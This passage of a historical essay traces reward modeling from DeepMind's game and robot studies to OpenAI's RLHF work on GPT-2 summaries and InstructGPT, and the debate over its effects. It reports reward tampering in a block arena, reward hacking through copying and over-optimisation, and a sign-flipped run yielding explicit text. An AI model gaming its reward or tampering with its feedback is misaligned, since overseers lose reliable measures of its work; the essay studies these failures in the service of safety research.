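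A second version of the arena tested reward tampering, which had been mostly hypothetical in 2018. The arena contained two red blocks, and the distance between them determined the ordinary agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, collected the maximum reward until the episode ended, and mostly ignored the apples. Only agents trained with ReQueST did the task. Their reward came from the reward model rather than the blocks, and the contractors had marked being close to a block as bad.

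This worked because a person can see an agent bump into a block. Rahtz and colleagues point out that a future system might tamper in ways people can't recognise, and that guarding against this would need further progress on debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling.

### A house with people in it

The largest study took place in the Playhouse, a simulated house where one player sets tasks or asks questions and another responds. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) used the request "Put the ball close to the box" to show why such tasks are hard to score. Putting the ball inside the box may get it as close as possible, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box.

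DeepMind's team began with imitation and left learning from rewards for later. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) explains that an agent behaving at random would need far more interaction with people than was feasible, and that people are more willing to keep playing with an agent that shows basic intelligence.

A year later, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) took that step in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters watched recordings and marked the moments when the player moved closer to the goal or further from it. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes. The number of marks was more than 900 times the number of human answers per Atari game in 2017.

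Abramson and colleagues had raters mark progress within an episode because two Playhouse episodes are rarely similar enough to compare. The two players may talk about different things in different rooms, and even episodes that start out the same soon diverge. Comparison is easier with a language model, which can answer the same text twice so that a person can compare the answers. If a rater marks progress between two moments in a Playhouse episode, the later one counts as preferred, and the reward model learns from such pairs with the same Bradley–Terry formula as in 2017.

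The agent's reward at each step is the change in the reward model's estimate, so the total reward depends only on the difference between the estimates at the start and end of an episode. If the agent picks up a cup and drops it again, the gain and loss should cancel. In principle, this removes the incentive that kept the CoastRunners boat circling, as long as the estimate returns to its old value.

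During training, the program recreated the room from a recorded episode and replayed the human player's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The replayed player couldn't respond to the agent's actions, for example by answering a clarifying question.

In live tests afterwards, people judged 89 percent of the agent's interactions successful, about 93 percent of the rate for human players in the same role. The agent also did significantly better than one trained only by imitation. Other agents, trained on programmed rewards for six simple tasks such as counting objects or putting one next to another, did well on those tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up. These results are better evidence for learned rewards than the Atari experiments, because people's requests in the Playhouse had no underlying score to recover.

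The study also bears on the agenda's second challenge, feedback distribution. Abramson and colleagues say that a reward model like theirs is useful only for behaviour close to what the agent currently does, so people have to keep marking the agent's behaviour as it changes. They tried this on one kind of task, building towers. The first round used 55,000 episodes, and the second added 66,000 from the improved agent, which then outscored human players. Raters still mark what looks like progress at the time, so an agent might avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

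Playhouse agents also answered questions, and the reward model scored their answers, so DeepMind was judging language as well as using it for instructions. But feedback improved the agents' movement much more than their answers, and the researchers suggested borrowing ideas from work on dialogue systems.

### The order of events, and the missing step

| Date | Study | Setting | Source of the learned reward | Main challenge |
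|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Bahdanau and colleagues | Grid of blocks | Examples of completed instructions | Amount of feedback |
| September 2019 | Cabi and colleagues | Robot arm | Curves for 2,680 recordings | Amount of feedback |
| December 2019 | Reddy and colleagues | Flat map, car racing | Simulated users | Unacceptable outcomes |
| January 2022 | Rahtz and colleagues | 3D arena | Curves for 700 invented videos | Unacceptable outcomes |
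| November 2022 | Abramson and colleagues | Simulated house | 5.1 million marks | Feedback distribution |

DeepMind continued to work on agents that follow instructions after this period. In March 2024 the company, by then called Google DeepMind, announced SIMA, an agent that it trained and tested in nine commercial video games and four research environments (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) lists the Playhouse among the research environments.

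None of the five studies focused mainly on the reward-result gap or tested the recursive step. The people who judged robots, apples and towers could see for themselves whether the agent was succeeding, so they didn't need a helper. Reddy and colleagues left recursive reward modeling for future work, as did Rahtz and colleagues two years later.

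## How did OpenAI carry the method over to language models?

In September 2019, the same month DeepMind published its work on the robot arm, Ziegler and seven colleagues at OpenAI applied reward modeling to four text tasks. In two of them, a language model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

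### A text predictor as a policy

The researchers started with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the web. GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each of 50,257 possible next tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, GPT-2 is already a policy, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. An Atari agent, by comparison, chooses one of 18 joystick actions.

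Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The reward model began as a second copy of the same network, with a new final layer so that it took a prompt and a response and output one number. It could therefore process English before it was trained on any human judgments, whereas the Atari reward models had started from scratch.

Training then went as follows:

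1. The original model writes four responses to each prompt, and a labeller picks the best.
2. The reward model trains on these choices, going through them only once so that it doesn't memorise them.
3. The policy, which starts as a copy of the original model, writes 2 million responses. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes responses with high reward likelier, while limiting how much any single update changes the policy.
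4. In the online runs, labellers also judge the policy's latest responses, and the reward model retrains 19 times along the way.

The researchers hoped at first that the policy and the reward model could share one network, which would save computation and might help the reward model keep up with the policy. Sharing layers had already failed on Atari, and the researchers couldn't get it to work with language models either. The policy learned from 2 million responses and the reward model from at most 60,000 labels, so a shared network either learned too little from the labels or memorised them.

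### One choice out of four

Reading a Reddit post takes much longer than reading one more short summary of it, so it makes sense to get more than one pairwise comparison from each post. An earlier version of the system asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from each other, and their ratings drifted as the policy improved. Many ratings also clustered around 7 and 8, so a careless labeller could easily pass the quality checks.

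Let r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards that the reward model gives to the four responses, and let r_b be the reward of the one the labeller picked. The loss is:

loss = −log [ exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)) ]

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. The fraction is a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The reward model then predicts a probability of 0.46 that the labeller will pick the first response and 0.10 that they will pick the last. The loss is 0.79 if they pick the first and 2.29 if they pick the last. With two responses instead of four, the fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula used in 2017.

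For language models, the reward model scores the whole response once, whereas the Atari formula added up a separate reward for every step of a clip. The reward model therefore doesn't need to assign credit to individual tokens.

### The KL penalty

A policy trained only to raise the reward model's output would soon stop writing English. When Ziegler and colleagues tested this, using a program's estimate of how positive the text was as the reward, one continuation contained the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". As in Pong in 2017, the policy had moved beyond the cases where the scores were reliable.

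To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward, a technique that they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The policy gives the response the probability π(y|x), and the original model gives it ρ(y|x). The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL penalty is named after it.

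For news articles, β was 0.1. If a summary is 20 times more likely under the policy than under the original model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30. The researchers had rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the original model's responses had a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty equals 0.3 standard deviations of those scores. For Reddit posts, β was 0.03, and the same ratio would give a penalty of 0.09.

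A 4 percent rise in the probability of each token makes a 75-token summary about 20 times likelier. If each token became 50 percent likelier, the penalty at β = 0.1 would be 3.04, which almost no summary could offset with a higher reward.

The penalty also determines what the best possible policy looks like:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best policy multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. At β = 0.1, a summary with a reward 0.30 higher than another gets an extra factor of exp(3), or about 20. A response that the original model would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very high. The researchers could estimate this optimum in the test with the sentiment program. Their policies were well short of it after 2 million responses, but longer training closed most of the gap.

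In the style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task. Labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic.

### What changed from Atari

| | Atari, 2018 | Text, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | None, then imitation of a few recorded games | A network already trained on web text, for both policy and reward model |
| Length of the decision sequence | Continuous play for 50 million steps, judged in clips of 25 | One response of 24 to 75 tokens, judged whole |
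| Who can check the answer | A program that reads the game's score | Only people, who often disagree |
| What limits exploitation of the reward model | Online feedback | The KL penalty, plus online feedback for the best summaries |

The differences in the first two rows made the problem easier. GPT-2's first attempts were already readable, so people could compare them without the demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues had needed. Judging whole responses also ruled out exploits that depended on the timing of the reward, like the one in Hero.

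When an Atari agent went wrong, the researchers could look up its true score, but summaries have no true score, which made them harder to evaluate. Ziegler and colleagues evaluated most of their models with labellers from Scale AI, the company that had also supplied the training labels. They called this "perilous" because a policy could satisfy the labellers even if the labellers weren't judging what the researchers cared about.

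### Style needed few labels

For the style tasks, 5,000 choices were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for description. Models trained on 20,000 choices did about equally well. The smaller number was probably enough because the pretrained network already distinguished happy text from unhappy text, so the labels only had to show which kind people wanted.

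Online feedback made no difference here either. Models did equally well whether their reward model was trained only on the original GPT-2's responses or received new labels throughout training. On Atari, freezing the reward model had led to persistent reward hacking in three games, though the comparison isn't exact, because the Atari agents started from scratch and had no KL penalty.

The researchers also trained a policy on the output of a sentiment classifier, a program trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one in 77 percent of cases.

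### The smart copiers

Training the model to summarize took 60,000 choices by labellers. They preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying, and when they looked at the summaries, they saw that the model was mostly copying from the source text. The table gives the share of summary sentences that also appear in the source text and the number of summaries, out of 30, that the researchers themselves judged accurate.

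| Version of GPT-2 | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| Trained on labellers' choices | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |
| Trained on both | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |

The fine-tuned model copied selectively. It began 78 percent of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1 percent when the article opened with something uninformative, such as "Winner:". The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the model may not have learned to do this from the human labels.

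The model copied partly because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. OpenAI instructed labellers to mark down false statements but gave them no instructions about copying. When the original model happened to copy, its summary was true, so the labels reinforced copying. The other versions of the model paraphrased, often badly, for example by swapping people's names.

But accuracy can't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They even slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text over the trained model's summaries. The researchers disagreed with these judgments, and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that announced the work, attributes the labellers' preference to a shortcut. They wanted to work quickly, and checking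 whether a summary copies the text is much faster than checking whether it is good. The reward model then learned this shortcut accurately, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped, as with the 2017 robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

This reading fits the Reddit results better than the news results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also found that labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, where the preference was strongest, and concluded that the labellers' judgments were reasonable. In 13 cases the human-written summary left out a key point, probably because the news sites had written it for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. On Reddit posts, however,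 their better-trained labellers gave low marks to summaries that copied the opening sentences. In 2019, labellers had preferred such summaries to the human-written ones 97 percent of the time.

### Disagreement and the half-hour deadline

The labels were noisy as well as skewed. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same response out of four, which would happen 25 percent of the time by chance:

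| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |

Even the researchers, who knew what they wanted, disagreed with one another on nearly four choices in ten. The instructions didn't specify whether an accurate summary that misses the point is worse than one that gets the point but contains an error. On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. A shortcut shared by the labellers would produce this pattern, though the researchers' figures come from only 100 questions per task.

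The researchers suggested asking for something less ambiguous, such as a description of a summary's flaws. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worst but still agree that each has found a real one.

They blamed much of the poor quality on online feedback, though it did seem to help with summaries. Labellers preferred a model trained with online feedback to one trained without it about 65 percent of the time. (For Reddit, the figure is 71 percent in the paper's introduction and 64 percent in its results table.) Results also varied a good deal between training runs, and repeating each experiment with people was too expensive, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

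Online data collection meant that labelling, reward model training and policy training all ran at once. A bug in any of the three broke the whole run, and the team often had to switch back to working offline to find it. Labels had to come back about 30 minutes after the policy generated the text, which left Scale AI little time to check them. By the time it identified a bad labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The team often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

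Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed collecting labels in batches. People label a large batch, the reward model trains on it, and the policy then trains against the fixed reward model. Then people label a batch of the new policy's responses, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have time to check the labels and can debug each part separately. But the reward model's errors can't be corrected until the next batch of labels, so the KL penalty has to keep the policy from exploiting them until then.

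### A flipped sign

One run went wrong because of a coding bug, which better labelling could not have prevented. While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained to produce whatever the reward model rated lowest. Normally this would give gibberish, because it also reverses the KL penalty, which then rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language instead of keeping it close. But the same bug reversed the penalty's sign a second time, which restored it, and the policy kept writing fluent English.

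The task was to write text with positive sentiment, and the instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem after training finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A more accurate reward model would have made the output worse, because it would have identified more precisely which text people most disliked.

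As a remedy, they suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With such a cord, the labellers could have ended the run.

### Summaries again, with better labels

The 2020 study kept the basic method but changed most of the parts that had gone wrong. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected all 64,832 comparisons in batches instead of online. They trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the start of a news article already produces a summary good enough to make news a poor test. Labellers went back to choosing between two summaries.

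The researchers also worked much more closely with the labellers. They first did many comparisons themselves to find out where they disagreed. In paid training, new labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The team answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the least reliable labellers. It paid labellers by the hour, so nobody earned more by taking shortcuts.

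On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). Chance agreement is 50 percent with two options, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. In 2019, though, labellers had agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with each other.

The models were larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. This time OpenAI trained each model on human-written summaries before any reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty measured drift from this supervised model instead of from the raw text predictor.

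Stiennon and colleagues then asked people to compare each model's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written. People preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries 61 percent of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43 percent of the time. The larger feedback-trained model did better than both. Its summaries tended to be long, and labellers like length because it lets a summary cover more, but after a correction for length they still preferred them about 65 percent of the time. The model also summarised news articles well, although all its feedback had been on summaries of Reddit posts.

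The 2020 model also no longer relied on copying. About 46 percent of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the same order in the post, slightly less than the 49 percent for the supervised model of the same size. Better labels probably explain some of the change, but perhaps not most of it. In 2019, the version of GPT-2 first trained on human-written summaries copied only 6 percent of its sentences on Reddit, even with the old labels. The 2020 study changed the labellers, model size, starting point and collection method at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

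The study also does not show that giving feedback was the best use of the thousands of hours labellers spent on it. The researchers wanted to compare their models with one trained on summaries that labellers had spent the same time writing, but this was too expensive. They trained the supervised models on summaries that Reddit users had posted. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

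### What too much optimisation did

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy can be optimised against a fixed reward model before the reward stops matching human preferences. They trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labellers compare the summaries with the human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more, the predicted quality kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

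One post was about a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge for a month. The most heavily optimised policy wrote a summary that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. Nearly all its summaries followed this template, whatever the post was about, though a reader could still make out the gist.

The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 14 from the supervised model, so a typical summary it wrote was exp(14), or about 1.2 million, times more likely under that policy than under the supervised model. For the policy that wrote about the fridge, the divergence was around 250. The useful range was therefore fairly wide, but OpenAI could find where it ended only by collecting new human judgments, not by using the reward model.

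This is another form of the reward hacking seen in the Atari experiments. It seems to happen when optimising any imperfect measure. The researchers saw the same problem, sooner and at a lower level of quality, when they optimised ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. The reward model also had at least one identifiable bias, towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76 percent of the time.

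### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from a single task to nearly anything a customer might type. They began with GPT-3 and prompts that customers had submitted to earlier versions of the system. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for supervised training, then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a larger set. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train the policy, with a KL penalty on every token. Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size they preferred it 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labellers who had supplied no training data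 had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of its own trainers. The paper took its aim of acting on the user's intentions from DeepMind's 2018 agenda. Jan Leike, who had led that agenda, was by then one of the two leaders of the OpenAI team that built InstructGPT.

Later methods removed parts of this procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists several of them, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula but trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

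## Why did OpenAI move preference learning to language?

The evidence about why OpenAI's researchers moved to text comes from what they wrote in 2019, what OpenAI had available at the time, and what the participants said years later. The later accounts need the most caution, because by then ChatGPT had made the method famous and controversial.

### The reasons given in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that researchers had so far combined preference learning with deep networks only in fairly simple simulated environments. They argued that people in the real world would probably have to use language, "a rich medium for expressing value-laden concepts", to give an AI system a complex goal. OpenAI's announcement gave the example of "don't lie", a criterion that reward learning could build into a language model's training but that wouldn't apply to an Atari agent, which makes no statements.

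The paper added that language matters most when an agent has to communicate back to a person so that the person can supervise it better, and cited debate, amplification and DeepMind's recursive reward modeling. Debate and amplification depend on questions, answers and arguments, but recursive reward modeling depends on them less because its agents needn't communicate in text. A team building debate therefore needed a language model sooner than a team building recursive reward modeling. This is an inference from the designs, but it fits what each organisation did.

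OpenAI also cited capability as a reason, calling the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". It said reinforcement learning could correct mistakes that supervised learning would miss, and that programmed rewards could make text worse. The paper itself gives similar practical reasons, pointing to language tasks that have too few training examples or where a programmed reward is a poor proxy for the real goal.

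Seven months earlier, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI had argued for using language to study human judgement. They wrote that safety researchers often worked on simple tasks in video games, robotics and grid worlds, but that problems with human judgement might appear only in more realistic settings, such as a discussion of a question about values. Debates in ordinary language were "well beyond" the AI systems of the time, so they proposed experiments in which people would play the debaters as well as the judge.

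Their informal trials had already turned up one such problem. Two debaters argued over a question in theoretical computer science, one of them defending the wrong answer, while a layperson watched. The layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater didn't notice or correct. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. Clips from a game wouldn't have exposed this failure, because they contain no argument to misunderstand.

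The article also describes a system that would first learn how the world works from books and internet text, then learn from human answers which of the patterns it had found were good. Ziegler and colleagues did almost exactly this with GPT-2, which had already learned from its training text and which they then trained on labellers' choices.

### GPT-2 and the people who built it

These arguments would have applied just as well in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that he had meant to finish a language version of the method in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He says both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who went on to develop the first GPT model, helped him try the idea on an LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text, but it didn't look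 promising enough to scale up.

By 2019 OpenAI had a much better starting point in GPT-2. Three of the preference paper's eight authors, Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the GPT-2 paper. Amodei's website credits him with leading the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-inventing RLHF. Even so, according to Christiano, the preference team had to build a lot of its own infrastructure because its work ran in parallel with GPT-2.

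The wish to train on human feedback also influenced GPT-2. The journalist Karen Hao describes this in *Empire of AI*, which Remmelt Ellen quotes at length in a critical essay, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025). Amodei wanted to take preference learning beyond toy environments, but GPT-1 was too limited. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Radford collected a larger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of larger models, ending with one of 1.5 billion parameters. Hao's book appeared years later, but Amodei told her this in the year of the work, so it is better evidence than most of the recollections.

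### What the participants remembered

Amodei, who left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded the AI company Anthropic with them in 2021, later put it more strongly. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published in December 2024, he said that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that the existing models weren't smart enough for RLHF.

Amodei's explanation can't be the whole reason, because another co-founder immediately added a second one. He said the scaling work belonged to the safety team, partly because the team thought that forecasting AI progress would make people take safety seriously. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more size and data, partly justified the effort to train GPT-3. Hao adds that Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over competitors and to use all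 ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Other leaders had their own reasons, including the company's public profile. Amodei's explanation therefore fits GPT-2 much better than GPT-3.

Irving's account is closer to the 2019 paper. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he said that he, Christiano and Amodei had been studying safety methods through thought experiments and toy mathematical models. Eventually they wanted to test methods in which people and machines talk a problem through, which people do in language.

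Irving also gave an argument that isn't in the paper. He thinks aligning any system will require language plus whatever the system's task involves. For a robot arm, researchers would have to build both a language system and a working robot. If the task is also language, they don't need to build a second system.

Summarisation appealed to the team for a similar reason. It seemed to be a closed task, in which a judge needs only the article and the summary. Irving later decided this was wrong, because a good summary may use facts that aren't in the article to explain jargon or convert a currency.

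The three researchers didn't all expect the same thing from larger models. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving recalled a disagreement with Amodei from 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it was scaled up, in which case feedback on a large language model could be a big part of the solution. Irving doubted this, because data from systems at or below human level might not show how systems above it would behave. He wanted a large language model because he needed one to build debate. Irving was recalling Amodei's opinion some seven years later, but his account would explain how they could agree on the project and disagree about what it would achieve.

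### One team's choice

Christiano writes that Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was more convinced than Christiano himself that language was the most important domain. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and that team completed the 2019 paper. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024), Irving led OpenAI's Reflection Team. In 2019 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* described debate as part of OpenAI's work on learning what people want and on scaling up safety methods.

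Much of OpenAI was working on other things, such as training agents to play the video game Dota 2 and a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. According to Hao, many of its researchers doubted that language was the way forward until GPT-2 made them reconsider. The robotics team kept having hardware problems, which made its progress slow and expensive. Christiano says John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, turned to language models only after GPT-3 had done so well compared with other approaches. Irving's team had committed to language models about two years before that.

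### Was it for the sake of products?

Ellen reads the same history differently. He argues that Amodei and Christiano used RLHF to make GPT usable "in superficially safe ways", and therefore possible to sell. He notes that even the abstract of the 2017 paper emphasises making human oversight cheap enough for practical use. He describes his essay as a countercase rather than a balanced analysis, but the dates allow a partial test of his claim.

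| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Christiano and Radford try preference learning on an LSTM |
| Early 2019 | OpenAI sets up a for-profit arm |
| April 2019 | OpenAI researchers show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| September 2019 | OpenAI publishes its preference learning results on text |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 to customers through an API |

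The paper came out nine months before the API, so OpenAI's customers can't have prompted it. That doesn't rule out commercial pressure, because OpenAI already had investors to satisfy. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a short summary of Hao's reporting, notes that Microsoft's investment made it OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising its research.

Hao's account of the demonstration for Gates suggests that the two motives overlapped. Dota 2 and the robotic hand hadn't impressed Gates, who wanted an AI that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. GPT-2 could summarise documents to some extent, so the researchers trained a larger version on tasks closer to what he wanted. Irving's team was working on summaries in the same year. Irving said it did so because summaries were easy to judge, but an investor also had reasons to care about them.

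The best evidence against a commercial origin is the 2017 prototype, which came well before the for-profit arm. The account of the prototype rests on Christiano's memory, but there is also some evidence from the time. In 2017 Amodei gave holding a good conversation as an example of a task for which nobody can write a reward, and the 2018 debate paper described agents arguing in ordinary language. The researchers' interest in language therefore predates the for-profit arm, though commercial prospects may have helped them get computing power and colleagues.

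Products mattered more later. Christiano recalls that the 2020 follow-up work on summaries refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led this group, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT.

### Did RLHF mainly advance safety or capability?

The effects of the work have to be judged separately from the good intentions behind it. Christiano defends the work by arguing that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in the deeper problem of what happens when people can't judge the results. In his view, someone had to make the simple version work first, and debate and recursive reward modeling both build on it. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable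 the models were and made progress more abrupt once people found out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in its comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also did not accept that someone else would soon have done the same. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, no other capabilities lab had set up its own RLHF system. The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

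Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its training as a conversational assistant, its ease of access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on well-written dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Comparisons he had seen between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, suggested a real but modest difference.

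Habryka and Christiano's disagreement narrowed when they put numbers on it. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected this money to go more directly towards that goal. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks. All these figures are guesses, and Habryka worried at least as much about the number of companies joining the race.

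He later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023, as a natural experiment. Sydney behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable", and he believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF. He was relying on another commenter's guess about the training, so the comparison is suggestive at most. A more general point in the same thread also supports him. Average scores on tame test questions reveal little about how a chatbot will behave when thousands of users try to provoke it, and a large company cares a lot about that behaviour.

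OpenAI's 2020 results on summaries also count against the claim that supervised training works nearly as well. But those supervised models learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and Christiano was talking about training on good dialogues, so the results don't settle whether the claim holds for chatbots.

Ellen argues in his essay that RLHF deserves little credit for safety, since customers and regulators would have forced any company to fine-tune its models for many of the same purposes. If he is right, RLHF also deserves less blame for speeding up AI, which weakens part of his case. His more serious criticism is of the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

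Christiano partly agrees with that charge. He thinks the main argument that he and his colleagues did harm concerns safety researchers' involvement in training language models, not RLHF. But the two are hard to separate if Amodei's recollection is even partly correct. A team that builds larger models for feedback research is responsible for some of the consequences of those models. The extent of that responsibility depends on whether OpenAI would have scaled up anyway, and by the time of GPT-3 its leaders had several other reasons to do so.

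The objection Christiano found most compelling was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suit smaller models. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He now thinks he was wrong by a factor of about 100.

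Irving told AXRP that methods for supervising a powerful system with limited human input also make AI more capable, because they get more out of the same input. He accepted that his work might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but he did it anyway because he saw no other way to oversee systems that people can't fully understand.

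## Why did DeepMind stay longer with games and control?

In 2019 DeepMind's safety researchers had the same method as OpenAI's, and their agenda had recommended natural language as a way to communicate with agents. But while OpenAI trained GPT-2 on labellers' choices, DeepMind's researchers kept working with robots and simulated worlds. Jan Leike's interview with the Future of Life Institute in December 2019, three months after OpenAI published its first results on text, comes closest to explaining why at the time. The rest of the evidence comes from later recollections, staff moves and the dates of DeepMind's language models.

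### Agents that act in the world

Leike's interviewer had brought up debate, amplification and the research at Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split hard questions into easier ones. Leike agreed that these projects had a lot in common with recursive reward modeling, since all of them tried to build a training signal for tasks that are too hard for people. He thought one of the big differences was the kind of system each group had in mind. His team wanted to "train the agents that do stuff in the world", while much of the discussion at OpenAI and Ought was about question answering and fine-tuning language models to do very difficult reasoning.

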